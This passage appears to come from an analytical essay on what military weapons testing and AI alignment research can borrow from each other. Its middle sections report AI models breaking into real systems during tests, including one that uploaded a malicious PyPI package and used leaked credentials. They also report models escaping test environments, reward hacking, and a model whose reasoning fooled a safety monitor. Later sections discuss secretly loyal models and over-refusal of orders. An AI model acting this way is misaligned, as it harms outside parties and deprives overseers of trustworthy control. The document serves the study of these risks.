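*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a more recent study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, set three stronger models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The study had no human players for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the scenario. A model may also treat nuclear weapons as an ordinary move if it detects that it is in a game.

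### Citations, words and disputes

Working together has given the two communities some common vocabulary. Judges write about alignment, a laboratory's contract cites the directive, and both communities talk about keeping a human in the loop. It has also given them a dispute that people in both fields had to follow. Shared citations are much rarer and do not seem to have come from the contracts. Most come from people who chose to work across both fields, such as a test pilot writing about AI safety or a safety researcher running war games.

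This counts against a simple version of the institutional explanation, in which contact leads to citation. But the contact was between procurement officials and executives, who negotiated until lawyers took over. The researchers with the most to learn from each other are probably the cleared alignment staff whom OpenAI promised to the Pentagon. They will be working on classified networks, under contracts that a US senator had to request from the defense secretary by letter. What they learn there about how a frontier model behaves in a headquarters may not appear in anything their colleagues outside can cite.

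## What each community could borrow

One field can adopt a practice from the other without citing its source. The safety case has already spread from engineering to AI, and a Pentagon testing guidebook now includes the search for reward hacking. Other practices have spread only partly.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, quotes a definition that comes from a British defense standard and begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Britain had formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965.

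Anthropic now writes similar documents about its models. In 2025 it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The nonprofit evaluator METR saw unredacted drafts and published an outside assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later METR (2026) released a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR originally judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

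Militaries have learned what can happen when a safety case has no skeptical reviewer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that wants to release a model has a similar reason to assume from the start that the model is safe.

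Some of the practice is hard to transfer. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas Anthropic's reports dealt with models it had already trained. A safety case also covers a specific use in a specific environment. In a safety case for its imagined loitering drone, the Army could specify the target, the size of the box and the type of ground. A general-purpose model has no such fixed conditions, so its developer's safety case has to cover nearly everything the model might do.

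### Realistic tests by an independent office

POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational testers assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress created an independent Pentagon office for such testing in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed tests. Two years later, the defense secretary canceled the gun after more testing.

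AI companies could usefully adopt a rule from the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which requires a set of test data that developers never see. The set must share no examples with the training data and must include conditions unlike those in training.

AI companies also need more realistic tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

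Claude Mythos 5 did the most worrying things. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

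Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Testers used to jammed radios and faulty maps might have thought to run a broken exercise on purpose, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

AI development has partly adopted independent testing. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's testing in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

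METR's investigation depends on the company's agreement, whereas the Pentagon's test office is independent by law. But the law has not protected the office from cuts. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink, arguing that it slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists 89 civilian positions in the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Remaining staff told GAO they had to cover types of warfare they did not know well.

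The office has also removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). An AI test office modeled on it would need a protected budget and a firm duty to publish, as well as formal independence.

Even a well-funded office would lack a method for the most capable models. The Pentagon's manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, until testers have better procedures for them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains part of the difficulty. Testers usually try a limited number of conditions and assume performance changes smoothly between them. They know from physics to look for sudden changes in an aircraft's behavior near the speed of sound, but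 no theory predicts where such changes will occur in most machine learning systems.

A realistic test of a capable model can also do real harm, as happened in the four incidents. Missile ranges have safety officers who can destroy a missile that strays off course. As a rough equivalent, Anthropic has added monitors that halt a test when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

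### Reporting near misses

The best-known system for reporting near misses comes from civil aviation. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. This lets investigators learn from many small errors before one causes a crash. The Senate's 2027 defense bill would create a repository of near misses involving military AI.

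AI companies have begun to disclose incidents voluntarily. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later and encouraged other companies to search their own records.

Incidents are harder to find than in aviation because often nobody was watching, whereas a pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth from January that it discovered only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found no other cases as severe.

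Investigators also can't rely on a model's statements. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Pilots may lie too, but investigators can check their accounts against flight data and decades of reports on the same aircraft. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models within months, and the four incidents involved four different models.

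All four were actual break-ins. The closest thing to a near miss is an attempt that a monitor blocks. Companies could share counts of blocked attempts before anyone suffers damage, but a company with good monitors would then report more near misses than a careless one. Aviation regulators handle this by not treating a high number of reports as a sign of guilt. AI companies would want similar assurances from regulators, and perhaps from their customers.

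### A named person for each system

Militaries try to make a particular person responsible for each weapon, partly so that someone will notice a problem no one else considers their job. In the imagined farmyard strike, the engineers and the soldier each knew part of the danger, but nobody was responsible for combining what they knew.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found the same failure among AI agents. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both targets with the data provided, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

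With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they saw. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organizing the teams. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary team, averaged across five models.

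| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | How much of the gain testing, noticing and fixing explain |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

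The safety lead was a programmer agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and had permission to change any file. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help, nor did sending all safety concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them. This suggests that the lead needs authority as well as a title, although the experiment did not test a lead without authority. The Army learned something similar from the F-18 shooting of 2003, when a board blamed an officer who had little real control over the Patriot system.

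The effect was weaker on a second task, a program that recommends news articles. A safety lead helped inconsistently on that task, and combining a lead with a written specification was again the most reliable. All the models were Anthropic's. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on bystanders in emergencies and on the *Challenger* disaster, and none of their 27 references is about military autonomy.

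Their safety lead was an AI agent. It can make sure that somebody checks the whole system, but it can't be court-martialed, and a military lawyer also wants someone who can be. A company that uses such a lead would still need to name a person who answers for the team's work and has the time and information to oversee it.

### Looking for reward hacking before fielding

The defense community has borrowed the idea of specification gaming from alignment research, at least on paper. The Pentagon's guidebook says that detecting and diagnosing "reward hacking" is a key job for people who test systems trained by reinforcement learning. It also describes how to look for hidden failures with software that uses each test result to choose the next test, moving toward conditions where the system does badly.

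Suppose the Army trained its drone in a simulator that counted a vehicle as destroyed whenever its icon disappeared. The drone might learn a maneuver that made the simulator lose track of the vehicle. It would score very well, and a test that used the same simulator would probably repeat the error. Testers would have to compare the score with what had happened to the vehicle, ideally on a real range. According to the guidebook, the tools for automated searches all assume that testers have an accredited simulation, so the quality of the search depends on the simulator.

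Alignment researchers have a further reason to look for reward hacking: a model that learns it in training may also misbehave in other settings. Anthropic built a simplified version of an earlier attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. A military that bought a general-purpose model would therefore want to know what reward hacking the model had learned in training, but few suppliers are likely to show customers their training records.

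The Pentagon instructs developmental testers, who work alongside the designers, to look for reward hacking in systems trained by reinforcement learning, but its manual for operational testers does not apply to those systems. A drone could pass its early tests and reach operational testing, where unrealistic rewards would be easiest to expose, with no agreed procedure for exposing them.

### Models that recognize a test

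Alignment researchers usually worry that a model will behave well in a test and worse outside it. But in the break-ins that Anthropic assessed, models did harm in the real world while reasoning that they were in a test.

Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated some part of the situation as fake.

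This matters to armed forces because they rehearse constantly, often with the same software and networks they would use in a war. A planning model used in exercises for years might mistake a real crisis for another exercise and recommend a strike it would otherwise advise against. Testers could run one scenario several times, changing only the signs that it was real, and compare the model's advice. They would need convincing fakes, such as messages that didn't seem written by another AI. Even these tests can't establish what a model would do in a real crisis, because a model that thought it was in a simulation would be right, as the models in Anthropic's simulations were.

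A second model that monitors the first may not catch the problem either. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A headquarters that used AI to check AI could easily try the same change.

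### Whom a military AI obeys

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. A leader attempting a coup needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems can do their work, the leader needs far fewer people. The paper warns about systems openly loyal to one leader and systems with secret loyalties that someone built in during training.

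In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person instructing them demands it. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals loyally and break the law for them.

Part of this idea has reached defense research. Browne and Bailey want an aligned military system to follow its commanders' goals and stay within "the bounds of lawful orders". These requirements conflict when a commander gives an unlawful order, so a test would have to include that case. Testers could give a model pairs of orders that differ in one respect, such as whether the people in a building are soldiers or members of parliament. They could also attach a legal opinion declaring an obviously unlawful order lawful, since real commanders can obtain such opinions.

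Soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, but they may normally presume that other orders are lawful. A model would need similar restraint. If one order in 10,000 is unlawful, a model that wrongly refuses 1% of lawful orders will refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one it receives. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic partly over who should decide what the company's AI may do, and would probably object strongly to those refusals. A model that refuses an order should also still accept shutdown, much as a soldier can refuse to fire without resisting arrest.

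Secret loyalties are harder to test for, because a model could obey the law in every scenario the testers thought of and change its behavior only when given a particular phrase. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who justified the action against Anthropic, feared hidden behavior of this kind from a supplier. Davidson and colleagues have the same fear about governments, which would be buying the models and commissioning the tests.

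### Reasons not to borrow

Testing methods built for limited missions may give false confidence about general systems. If a weapon completes 1,000 realistic trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time, provided the trials resemble later use. Nobody can draw up a representative sample of what people will ask a general-purpose model to do, and a model that detects the trials may behave differently afterward. Certifying that such a model has passed operational testing could be worse than not certifying it, because commanders might stop asking questions.

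Methods built for language models may be equally unsuitable for missiles. A missile's seeker has no written reasoning to inspect and cannot detect that it is being tested. It can still learn to rely on features peculiar to its test range, as the tank-spotting network in the old story learned to distinguish weather instead of tanks, but testers can discover this by flying it somewhere else. The test office's remaining staff have little time for methods that don't suit the weapons they test. By February 2026 they were overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs being fast-tracked to the field, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

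Some alignment researchers also do not want to improve weapons, and finding the flaw in a drone's reward would make the drone better at hitting vehicles. This objection is weaker for tests for unlawful orders, which are meant to limit what a government can do with its weapons. A researcher could reasonably help with those tests and refuse to work on targeting. But researchers have less control over methods they have already published, and the Pentagon's testers did not need anyone's permission to put reward hacking in their guidebook.
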